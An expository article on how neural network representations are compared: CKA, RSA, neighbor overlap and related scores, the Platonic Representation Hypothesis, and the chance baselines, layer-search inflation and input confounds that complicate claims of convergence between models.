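# Emergence without collapse in learned representations: what high agreement between models does and does not establish

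## What does it mean for two models to agree?

To produce an output, a neural network first turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called its representation of the input. Networks that different teams trained separately on different data often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In each network, for example, photographs of dogs lie close together and far from photographs of bridges. Many researchers take this similarity as a sign that the networks have learned the same structure, and some say they have learned the same meanings. But some of the similarity is due to chance, and a coarse comparison hides differences. Two networks can also match because both have collapsed, meaning they have lost most of the distinctions among their inputs, and have lost the same ones.

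The dispute matters in practice because engineers use similarity between networks when choosing a trained model to adapt to a new task, and neuroscientists use it to compare networks with brain recordings. The dispute also bears on whether a model trained only on text could represent the world in the same way as one trained only on images.

### From activations to a table of similarities

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. The representation of an input at a chosen layer is the vector of that layer's activations. For $n$ inputs and a layer of $p$ neurons, the representations form an $n \times p$ matrix $X$, with one row $x_i$ per input. A second model, with $q$ neurons at its chosen layer, gives an $n \times q$ matrix $Y$ for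 the same inputs in the same order.

Comparing $X$ with $Y$ entry by entry makes no sense. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the seventh column of one matrix need not correspond to the seventh column of the other. The two layers may also differ in width. Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the difficulty of matching the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain measurement, such as single-cell recordings or the small volumes of tissue that a scanner resolves.

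Researchers can instead start by comparing inputs with one another inside each model. They usually do this with the Gram matrix, $K = XX^{\top}$, whose entry $K_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j \rangle$ is the inner product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. The entry is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. The second model's Gram matrix is $L = YY^{\top}$. Both matrices are $n \times n$ whatever the widths of the layers, and row $i$ corresponds to the same input in both. Before computing them, researchers usually subtract the mean from every column of $X$ and $Y$, so that the average representation is at the origin. An agreement score then reduces the comparison of $K$ and $L$ to one number.

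### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores, that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The paper describes a world of events, $Z$, in which a photograph and a caption are different projections of an event. On this view, a model that learns the statistics of photographs and one that learns the statistics of captions are both learning about $Z$, and their representations should become more similar as the models master more data and tasks. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

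The hypothesis has two parts. One is that capable models come to represent the world in the same way. The other is that what they arrive at reflects the statistics of the underlying world, and for this part Huh and colleagues offer a concrete candidate. They consider an idealised world of discrete events and a family of contrastive learners, which are models trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best possible learner of this kind has a Gram matrix that equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

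$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

This quantity is positive when $x_a$ appears near $x_b$ more often than its overall frequency predicts. If every observation records its event one-to-one, with nothing lost, then pictures and words have the same co-occurrence probabilities as the events behind them, and both learners learn the same table. Real captions lose a lot of information, and the paper acknowledges that the proof strictly covers only the lossless case.

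Others have questioned what "shared" and "reality" mean here. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". This wording leaves open which transforms are harmless. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but calls the Platonic account unmotivated, partly because an underlying distribution of events is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge to. That objection is stronger against the slogan than against the formal version, in which representations converge to a definite table of numbers.

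The original evidence uses neighbor overlap, which its inventors call mutual k-nearest neighbors. For each input $i$, one lists the $k$ inputs whose representations lie nearest to it in the first model, $N_X(i)$, does the same in the second model, $N_Y(i)$, and takes the share that the two lists have in common, averaged over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

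A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ neighbors in both models, and 0 means that no input shares any.

In the main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. At each layer, they represented an image by the vision model's summary vector and a caption by the average of the language model's vectors for its words. They truncated extreme activations and scaled every vector to length one. For each image-caption pair, they then found the ten images nearest to the image and the ten captions nearest to the caption, and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. They tried all pairs of layers and kept the highest score because they did not know at which layers agreement would arise.

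Agreement rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability, measured by how well it predicted four million tokens (word fragments) of web text. CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, agreed with the language models more than the purely visual models did, but lost some of that agreement after further training on image classification. Longer and more detailed captions also raised agreement, as one would expect if it were limited by information missing from the text.

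A companion experiment compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places, again with ten neighbors, and sorted the models by how many of 19 classification tasks they could handle. The models that handled more tasks agreed more with one another, while the weak ones differed from each other in many ways.

Although the trend is clear, agreement is low. The highest image-text score was 0.16, which means that on average 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbors were also among the ten nearest neighbors of its caption. Randomly re-pairing images and captions would give about 0.01, so the overlap is far above chance, though searching for the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real differences.

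Their result also depends on the score they chose. They first tried centered kernel alignment, which compares the whole of both Gram matrices, and found only a very weak trend, even among models of one modality. They switched to comparing nearest neighbors, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. When they varied the number of neighbors in a hybrid of the two scores, the trend became clearer as the number decreased. So the original evidence is about which inputs are close to each other, and it offers much less support for a match between the full Gram matrices.

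### What the other scores compare

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, became a standard tool through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In its linear form, with $X$ and $Y$ centered, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The numerator equals the sum of $K_{ij} L_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with each matrix read as one long list, and it runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, reflecting it, reordering its neurons or enlarging it uniformly leaves the score unchanged. Stretching one direction more than the others does change it.

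The same formula, rewritten in terms of the directions along which each representation varies, shows where its weight falls:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i^X$ is proportional to the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th principal direction, and $u_i^X$ gives the inputs' relative positions along that direction. If two models share two directions, and the first direction has ten times the variance of the second in both models, the first contributes a hundred times as much to the numerator.

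Kornblith and colleagues regard this weighting as a merit, because networks that start from different random weights develop similar large directions, and because training responds to the scale of a direction. They also tested whether similarity scores can match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten copies of one convolutional image classifier from different starting weights and checked, for each layer of one copy, which layer of another copy scored highest. This was the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with a fitted linear map, and at most 15.1 percent with variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older family of scores. The result shows that CKA is good at identifying corresponding layers, but not that two layers with a high CKA hold the same fine detail.

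Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, starts from distances. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, the table of distances records which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Let $D_X$ and $D_Y$ be the two tables and $v(\cdot)$ the list of entries above the diagonal, one for each pair of inputs. Then

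$$\mathrm{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho\big(v(D_X), v(D_Y)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. With 1,024 inputs each list has 523,776 entries. Any stretching of the distances that keeps their order leaves the score unchanged. The effect of a rotation depends on the kind of distance. Ordinary straight-line distance survives it, whereas a distance derived from the correlation between two activation vectors may not, as a table of such properties by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, records.

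Procrustes distance compares the points themselves, after rotating or reflecting one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_*}$$

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices $Q$ (rotations and reflections), and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of zero means a perfect fit, and larger distances mean worse fits. Unlike CKA, the distance depends on the scale of each representation, unless the researcher rescales them first.

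A fitted linear map gives the most latitude. One predicts each neuron of the first model as a weighted sum of the neurons of the second, chooses the weights $B$ that give the smallest error, and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

The score depends on direction, because $Y$ may predict $X$ well when $X$ predicts $Y$ badly. Any invertible linear change to $Y$, including one that shrinks some directions almost to nothing, leaves the score unchanged. But if $Y$ has at least as many linearly independent columns as there are inputs, the fit is perfect whatever $X$ contains. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related result, that a score unchanged by every invertible linear change cannot distinguish two representations that both span all the inputs.

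Which of these tolerances is right depends on the question. In Klabunde and colleagues' approach, one first decides which transformations leave a representation equivalent, then chooses a score that is unchanged by exactly those transformations. They give the example of word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these representations destroys information that someone reading the axes needs, so a score that tolerates rotation is wrong here.

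### Six inputs and two answers

A small example shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose each model has a single neuron, so a representation is one number, and the two models represent six inputs as follows.

| Input | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Both models separate a, b and c from d, e and f by a wide margin. Within each group, two of the inputs are swapped in model B compared with model A.

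After centering, the sum of squares is 15,009.3 in each model and the sum of products between the models is 15,001.3, so the correlation is 0.9995. With one neuron per model, linear CKA is the square of the correlation, about 0.999. Yet none of the six inputs has the same nearest neighbor in both models. From model A to model B, the nearest neighbor of a changes from b to c, that of b from a to c, and that of c from b to a. The second group repeats the pattern. Overlap at $k = 1$ is therefore zero, below the 0.2 that random re-pairing would give on average.

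CKA is high because the gap between the two groups accounts for 15,000 of the 15,009.3 units of variance, and differences within the groups account for the other 9.3. In both models, entries in the centered Gram matrix are all near 2,500 within a group and near −2,500 across groups. Rearranging the inputs within their groups could not bring CKA below 0.997.

Neighbor overlap can hide the difference just as well. At $k = 2$, each input's neighbors in both models are the other two members of its group, so the overlap rises from 0 to 1. This rise comes only from a change in the grain of the comparison, meaning how fine its distinctions are.

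| Score | What leaves it unchanged | Value for the six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, reordering of neurons, uniform scaling, a shift of all points | 0.999 |
| RSA (straight-line distance, Spearman) | The same, and any stretching of distances that keeps their order | 0.73 |
| Neighbor overlap | Anything that keeps each input's set of $k$ neighbors | 0 at $k=1$, 1 at $k=2$ |
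| Procrustes distance (centered) | Rotation, reflection, reordering of neurons, a shift of all points | 4, where each model's points have a norm of 122.5 |
| Fitted linear map, $R^2$ (centered) | Any invertible linear change to the predicting model; rotation and uniform scaling of the predicted one; a shift of all points | 0.999 |

RSA falls to 0.73 because it ranks distances, so the six short distances inside the groups affect the score out of proportion to their size. With an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, it would also be 0.999. All these values are correct, but a report of "99.9 percent similarity" that omits which score was used and the grain of the comparison would mislead most readers about whether the two models place a and b side by side.

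### Effective dimension, emergence and collapse

Since CKA gives most of its weight to the directions with the most variance, it helps to know how many such directions there are. The participation ratio measures this effective dimension. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of a representation along its principal directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix), then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

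*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the formula in this form to a network's hidden activations. If $m$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly $m$. If one of the $m$ shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between $m - 1$ and $m$. For this reason, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of a matrix's rank, and a lower bound on it. Three directions with variances 98, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1.04.

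Small directions can carry useful information even when the participation ratio is low. Suppose a model stored each input's group in the six-input example on one axis and its position within the group on a second. The participation ratio would be 1.001, but a later layer could still read either of the two distinctions.

Emergence, in this field, is the appearance during training of structure that nobody supervised directly. For example, Huh and colleagues took 20 color words, placed each in a few simple sentences, and computed the distances between the resulting representations in language models trained only on text, without direct supervision on which colors look alike. Laid out in three dimensions, the words fell into roughly the arrangement of a standard map of human color perception. A layout computed from how often pixel colors occur near one another in photographs came out much the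 same. An arrangement in which inputs that share attributes lie closer together is called semantic geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies its temporary appearance in models that learn to predict the next token.

Training can also remove distinctions between inputs. In complete collapse, the model gives every input the same representation. In dimensional collapse, the representations vary along only a few of the available directions. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, inputs with the same label share one point, and the points for different labels are equally far apart.

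### Four claims that a high score may serve

Writers cite high agreement as evidence for claims that differ greatly in strength. The weakest claim is dependence beyond chance, which means that the two models arrange the inputs more similarly than they would if one model's inputs were randomly re-paired with the other's. Such dependence shows that the models have something in common, but not what it is. Establishing it requires a chance baseline, which differs between scores and, for some scores, grows with layer width, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows.

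A stronger claim is that two models agree on how inputs relate to one another at a stated level of detail. In the six-input example, both models separate the same two groups but disagree on which inputs are next to each other. The Platonic hypothesis requires agreement at a fine level of detail, since a full model of reality would include the differences between similar things. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis's original experiment could not test this, because it used only 1,024 pairs, and an input's ten nearest neighbors in such a small set are often not very close to it. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

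Agreement may also serve as evidence that two models perform the same computation, meaning that they transform their inputs by similar steps and would respond alike to new ones. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similar representations can lead to different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations. The six inputs show how similar representations can lead to different outputs. If a later layer answers "yes" whenever the number it receives exceeds 50, the two models give identical answers. If the threshold is 2 instead, model A answers yes to c and no to b, while model B does the reverse. A CKA of 0.999 is compatible with both outcomes, because the score does not measure what the rest of the network does with the numbers.

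The most ambitious claim is that the models share meanings, so that a state in one is about the same thing as the matching state in the other. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that scores of this kind cannot establish this. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what makes a mental state represent dogs. Suppose dogs usually cause the state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. Correlation alone does not settle whether the state means "dog" and misrepresents the horse, or means "dog or horse in poor light" and is correct both times. Two models that shared this state, including its response to the horse, would match perfectly on every score above, but the match would not settle what the state means in either model.

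Landau and Keren favor theories in which what a state represents depends on its function: what the system uses it for, including what later parts of the system do with it. This function need not come from biological evolution. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, it can arise through learning, as feedback stabilizes the patterns that lead to success. On these theories, evidence about meaning would have to come from tasks and from the model's inner workings.

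They grant that the Platonic hypothesis has a modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of their data, and their objection doesn't apply to it. But Huh and colleagues also connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful science gets closer to the truth about the world. This stronger reading, unlike the modest one, needs an account of what the models' states are about.

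## How much agreement appears by chance?

Two unrelated representations still score above zero on most measures of agreement. One can measure how far above by randomly re-pairing the inputs, so that the first model's representation of a dog photograph is matched with the second model's representation of a bridge photograph. This preserves each model's arrangement of the inputs but removes the correspondence between the two arrangements. The average score over all re-pairings is the chance baseline. It has an exact formula for neighbor overlap and another for CKA, and the two formulas give very different values.

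### The baselines of neighbor overlap and CKA

Consider one input and its $k$ nearest neighbors in the first model. After re-pairing, the input's $k$ neighbors in the second model amount to a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs. Each neighbor on the first list therefore has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of appearing on the second, and the two lists share $k^2/(n-1)$ inputs on average. Overlap is the shared fraction of a list, so one divides by $k$:

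$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{overlap}_k] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

With ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, as in the image-text experiment of Huh and colleagues, the baseline is 10/1023, or 0.0098. That is about one shared neighbor for every ten inputs. Single re-pairings stay close to this average. If the inputs behaved independently, the overlap would typically vary by about 0.001, so the best score in that experiment, 0.16, is far above what chance would produce. The baseline is the same for every pair of models because the formula does not depend on the width of a layer or on how either model arranges the inputs.

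The baseline of CKA is less obvious. It comes from the numerator, the sum of the products $K_{ij} L_{ij}$. The diagonal entries compare each input with itself and are squared lengths, so they are never negative. Re-pairing shuffles the entries of $L$ but keeps diagonal entries on the diagonal, so the products there never cancel out.

The diagonal of $L$ adds up to its trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,L$, so a randomly placed diagonal entry averages $\mathrm{tr}\,L/n$. Multiplied by the diagonal of $K$, these entries contribute $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/n$. The off-diagonal entries contribute a little more. Because centering makes all the entries of a Gram matrix sum to zero, the off-diagonal entries of $L$ sum to $-\mathrm{tr}\,L$, and each averages $-\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n(n-1))$. The off-diagonal entries of $K$ sum to $-\mathrm{tr}\,K$, and the two minus signs cancel. Over random re-pairings $\pi$,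 the numerator is therefore on average

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, L_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\Big] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n(n-1)} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}$$

The denominator of CKA, $\lVert K \rVert_F \lVert L \rVert_F$, does not change when the inputs change places. And $\mathrm{tr}\,K/\lVert K \rVert_F$ is the sum of a representation's variances divided by the root of the sum of their squares, which is the square root of the participation ratio. So

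$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula in this form. Statisticians had long known it for the RV coefficient, an older score that equals linear CKA.

For 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 100 have an expected CKA of 100/1023, or about 0.10. At an effective dimension of 400, the expected CKA is 0.39. This value comes entirely from the shape of the two representations, so it is not evidence of moderate agreement. The baseline reaches 1 at the maximum effective dimension, $n-1$ for $n$ inputs, where every input is equally far from every other and any pairing of two such representations fits perfectly. With 10,000 inputs, the baseline at an effective dimension of 400 would fall to 0.04.

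Gröger and colleagues describe the same inflation in terms of layer width, since a wider layer has room for more directions. They ran 1,024 images through vision models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ mainly in width. The score that chance alone could reach rose with the combined width of the two layers being compared (correlation 0.88). But width only limits how large the effective dimension can be, so a layer of 4,000 neurons whose activity varies along 50 directions has the chance baseline for 50 directions.

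The effect also inflates scores between related representations. Gröger and colleagues consider two models that each take half of their variance from a common signal and half from independent noise. With unlimited inputs, their CKA would be 0.25. With a fixed number of inputs, it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. A high score can therefore be inflated even when some of the agreement is real.

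Judging a single result also requires knowing how much CKA varies across re-pairings, not just its average. In the earlier example of six inputs in two groups of three, each model had one neuron and CKA was 0.999. The effective dimension is 1, so the baseline is 1/5. But the two groups line up again in one of every ten random re-pairings, giving a CKA of 0.997 or more, so six inputs are too few to rule out luck at the usual 5 percent level.

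### Searching for the best layers

Many published comparisons contain another source of inflation. Like Huh and colleagues, their authors score every pair of layers and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that makes 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance results is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues give a bound. If chance scores fluctuate around a mean $\mu$ with a spread of $\sigma$, and $M$ is the number of layer pairs, the expected maximum is at most

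$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. The bound grows slowly, but it does grow, so a deeper model can look more similar to others because it offers more layers to search.

A simulation confirmed the effect using two artificial models whose layers were all independent random noise, each with eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The highest CKA across layer pairs was larger when the models had 128 layers than when they had two. Correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the highest score did not remove the effect, because the correction did not account for the picking.

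### Calibration by re-pairing

Gröger and colleagues' remedy works for any score, without a formula for its baseline. The procedure for comparing two layers is as follows.

1. Compute the score on the true pairing, $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model at random and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the observed score and the shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and read off a threshold $\tau$ that about 95 percent of the list does not exceed. With 200 shuffles, $\tau$ is the 191st of 201 values.
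4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, and 0.17 if it is 0.4. The p-value is the share of scores in the list that are at least as high as the observed score. With 500 shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.002.

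When the reported number is a maximum over layers, the same shuffle has to apply to every layer of the second model. One then recomputes the agreement for every layer pair, takes the maximum, and repeats this with new shuffles. The threshold comes from these chance maxima, so it also corrects for the search across layers.

If the two models are unrelated and the inputs are interchangeable, this procedure reports agreement at most 5 percent of the time. In simulations with several kinds of noise and widths from 128 to 2,048, Gröger and colleagues found error rates at or below that level, and the procedure still detected real signals of moderate strength. Inputs are not always interchangeable. If a test set contains many frames from each of a few films, for example, single frames are not independent, so one should shuffle within films or shuffle whole films.

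### What happened to the trend

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the image-text experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. They used the same 1,024 images and captions, took the best layer pair each time, and asked how closely each score followed the language model's ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
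| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The scores that compare whole arrangements lost about half or more of their correlation, while neighbor overlap kept nearly all of its correlation. A comparison of language models with video models showed the same difference, though overlap clearly rose only for the larger video models.

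After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbor overlap. But on CKA, most of the evidence that better models agree more was gone, and a claim of convergence depends on that evidence. A correlation of 0.45 remained, so Gröger and colleagues' wording, "largely disappears", is more accurate than saying that the trend vanished.

These results led Gröger and colleagues to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Its claim that models do not converge on distances is based on a further test, which used the Gaussian version of CKA. This version replaces inner products with a similarity that falls off with distance at an adjustable rate. When they made it fall off very steeply, so that only the closest inputs counted, raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. I would not be surprised if a real but modest agreement on distances failed this test.

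When similarity falls off this steeply with distance, each input is similar to almost nothing but itself. Every model's Gram matrix then looks much the same, so chance alone gives a score near 1 and differences between models barely change it.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues reply that the lost trend can come from how the correction treats a maximum over layers. Neighbor overlap has the same baseline at every layer of every model, but the baseline of CKA depends on effective dimension, which differs between layers. They argue that calibrating the highest CKA over all layer pairs therefore sets the threshold close to the largest baseline in the two networks. If that baseline rises faster with model size than the highest score does, the calibrated score falls, even if the models agree more at every layer of interest.

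They tested this on four families of language models, each paired with the same 17 vision models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between the score and the number of parameters, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family (parameters) | Best layers, raw CKA | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
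|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1 billion) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (7 to 30 billion) | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 to 13 billion) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia (0.07 to 6.9 billion) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

On LLaMA-1, calibration turned a rising trend into a falling one. The threshold rose by 0.033 from the smallest model to the largest, while the highest raw score rose by only 0.014. On Pythia, the raw score rose much faster than the threshold and the trend survived, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would drop. At a fixed middle or final layer, calibrated CKA rose with model size in all four families.

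BLOOMZ best fits the explanation that the layers were mismatched. In most of its models, the highest chance level was in the first two layers, while the highest scores mostly came from the last tenth of the network. The correction therefore subtracted one layer's chance level from another layer's score. When Shi and colleagues instead subtracted the chance level of the highest-scoring layers, the trend returned to 0.76. The same change left the LLaMA-1 trend at −0.91, because its highest chance level and highest scores were both in late layers. A mismatch between layers therefore doesn't explain the LLaMA-1 result. Its agreement beyond chance shrank with model size at the best-scoring layers but grew at the two fixed layers.

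They also dispute the role of the search, because in their measurements the average chance maximum exceeded the largest single baseline by less than 0.0001. Chance CKA hardly fluctuates with 1,024 inputs, so searching many layers adds little by itself. The chance maximum depends mainly on whether one of those layers has a high effective dimension.

Gröger and colleagues have shown that raw CKA cannot support a claim of growing agreement among models of different sizes, and that the growth in neighbor overlap does not come from chance. Shi and colleagues have shown that a calibrated maximum can lose its trend even while agreement at fixed layers rises, so losing the trend does not prove that models fail to converge globally. They have not shown that models do converge, and they call the question open. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.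 The results also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues truncated extreme values first. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step, the trend at the middle layer of BLOOMZ, with the average chance score subtracted, went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. The reversal in neighbor overlap is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis too.

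The original contrast also did not replicate clearly. Over 187 pairs, Shi and colleagues found that calibration lowered the correlation with ability from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for neighbor overlap. The uncertainty interval for the difference between these two changes includes zero. Their set of language models differed from the original set and lacked the largest LLaMA model, which may account for some of the discrepancy with the original result.

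### Debiased CKA

CKA's baseline comes from comparing each input with itself, so one can also correct for it by changing the score. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and adjusts the remaining sums, using an estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2012. Shi and colleagues prove that the average of debiased CKA over random re-pairings is exactly zero, regardless of the effective dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, the score typically differs from zero by about 0.0014, and it can be slightly negative. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, debiased CKA agreed closely with calibrated CKA.

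Results on real models conflict. Calibration should barely change a score whose baseline is already zero, and in Shi and colleagues' data the score's correlation with ability moved only from 0.37 to 0.36. Gröger and colleagues used the same estimator and report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Nobody has explained the difference, which is a reason for caution about the claim that global agreement stops growing.

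Debiased CKA has a weakness of its own, which matters most in neuroscience. It corrects for having only a sample of inputs, but not for having only a sample of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the score is then too low on average. If the full populations have effective dimensions $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, and one records $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons from them, the true value shrinks by a factor of roughly

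$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a + \gamma_a - 1} \cdot \frac{Q_b}{Q_b + \gamma_b - 1}}$$

With 200 neurons sampled from each of two perfectly aligned populations of dimension 300, the expected debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1. With few enough neurons, it can be arbitrarily close to zero. A low score between a model and a brain recording may therefore reflect a small number of electrodes rather than poor alignment.

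Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that also leaves out comparisons of a neuron with itself. In their simulations, it recovers the true value from small samples, apart from a small bias that remains because CKA is a ratio. The problem is milder when comparing two artificial networks, because researchers can read every neuron in a layer. Correcting for missing neurons then makes sense only if they regard the layer as a sample from a larger one.

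### Structure already present in the inputs

Every method so far uses random re-pairing as its baseline for no agreement. But two networks can agree far more than that baseline without having learned anything, because both receive the same inputs, and some pairs of inputs are more alike than others.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with an image classifier, ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every parameter of a trained one, then compared the first layers of the two on 20 small photographs. CKA was 0.99. It was lower, at 0.95, when they compared the trained network with a copy trained further on similar photographs.

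Random re-pairing does not correct for agreement that comes from the pixels. If photographs 1 and 2 both show a pale object against a blue sky, their pixels are similar, so any random network tends to give them similar activations. On the true pairing, the Gram matrices of two such networks both have a high entry for photographs 1 and 2. Re-pairing moves the high entry of the second matrix elsewhere, the score drops, and calibration counts the whole drop as agreement beyond chance. Debiased CKA does not correct for this agreement either, because the entry for photographs 1 and 2 is off the diagonal. A score above the re-pairing baseline shows that two arrangements are related, but not whether the relation comes from training or from the pixels.

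Gröger and colleagues passed identical inputs through unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But their inputs were Gaussian noise, which, unlike photographs, has no groups of similar items for both networks to preserve.

Cui and colleagues correct for the inputs directly. They compute a Gram matrix $K^0$ from the raw pixels and find the multiple of it that best fits the Gram matrix of each network. They subtract that multiple,

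$$K' = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\langle K^0, K \rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0 \rangle}$$

and compute CKA on what remains, after a small adjustment that keeps the remainder a valid Gram matrix. The two random networks then score 0.43, and the trained network and its descendant 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with each of 50 networks trained from scratch on the smaller photographs. They counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none of the pairs or 28 percent of them did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. With the corrected version, all of them did. From the fifth block on, no more than 4 percent did with either version,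 perhaps because networks that learn different categories differ in their later layers.

The correction assumes that pixel similarity affects a network's similarities linearly. Cui and colleagues found that more flexible curves improved the fit only slightly, mainly in deep layers. The correction can also remove learned agreement, if training taught both networks to attend to something that happens to correlate with pixel similarity. And it needs a single table of input similarities for both models, so it can't be applied when one model takes photographs and the other takes captions. The image-text results could therefore still reflect crude features of the inputs. If photographs of football matches are mostly green and their captions mostly contain scores, those features alone would produce matching neighbors.

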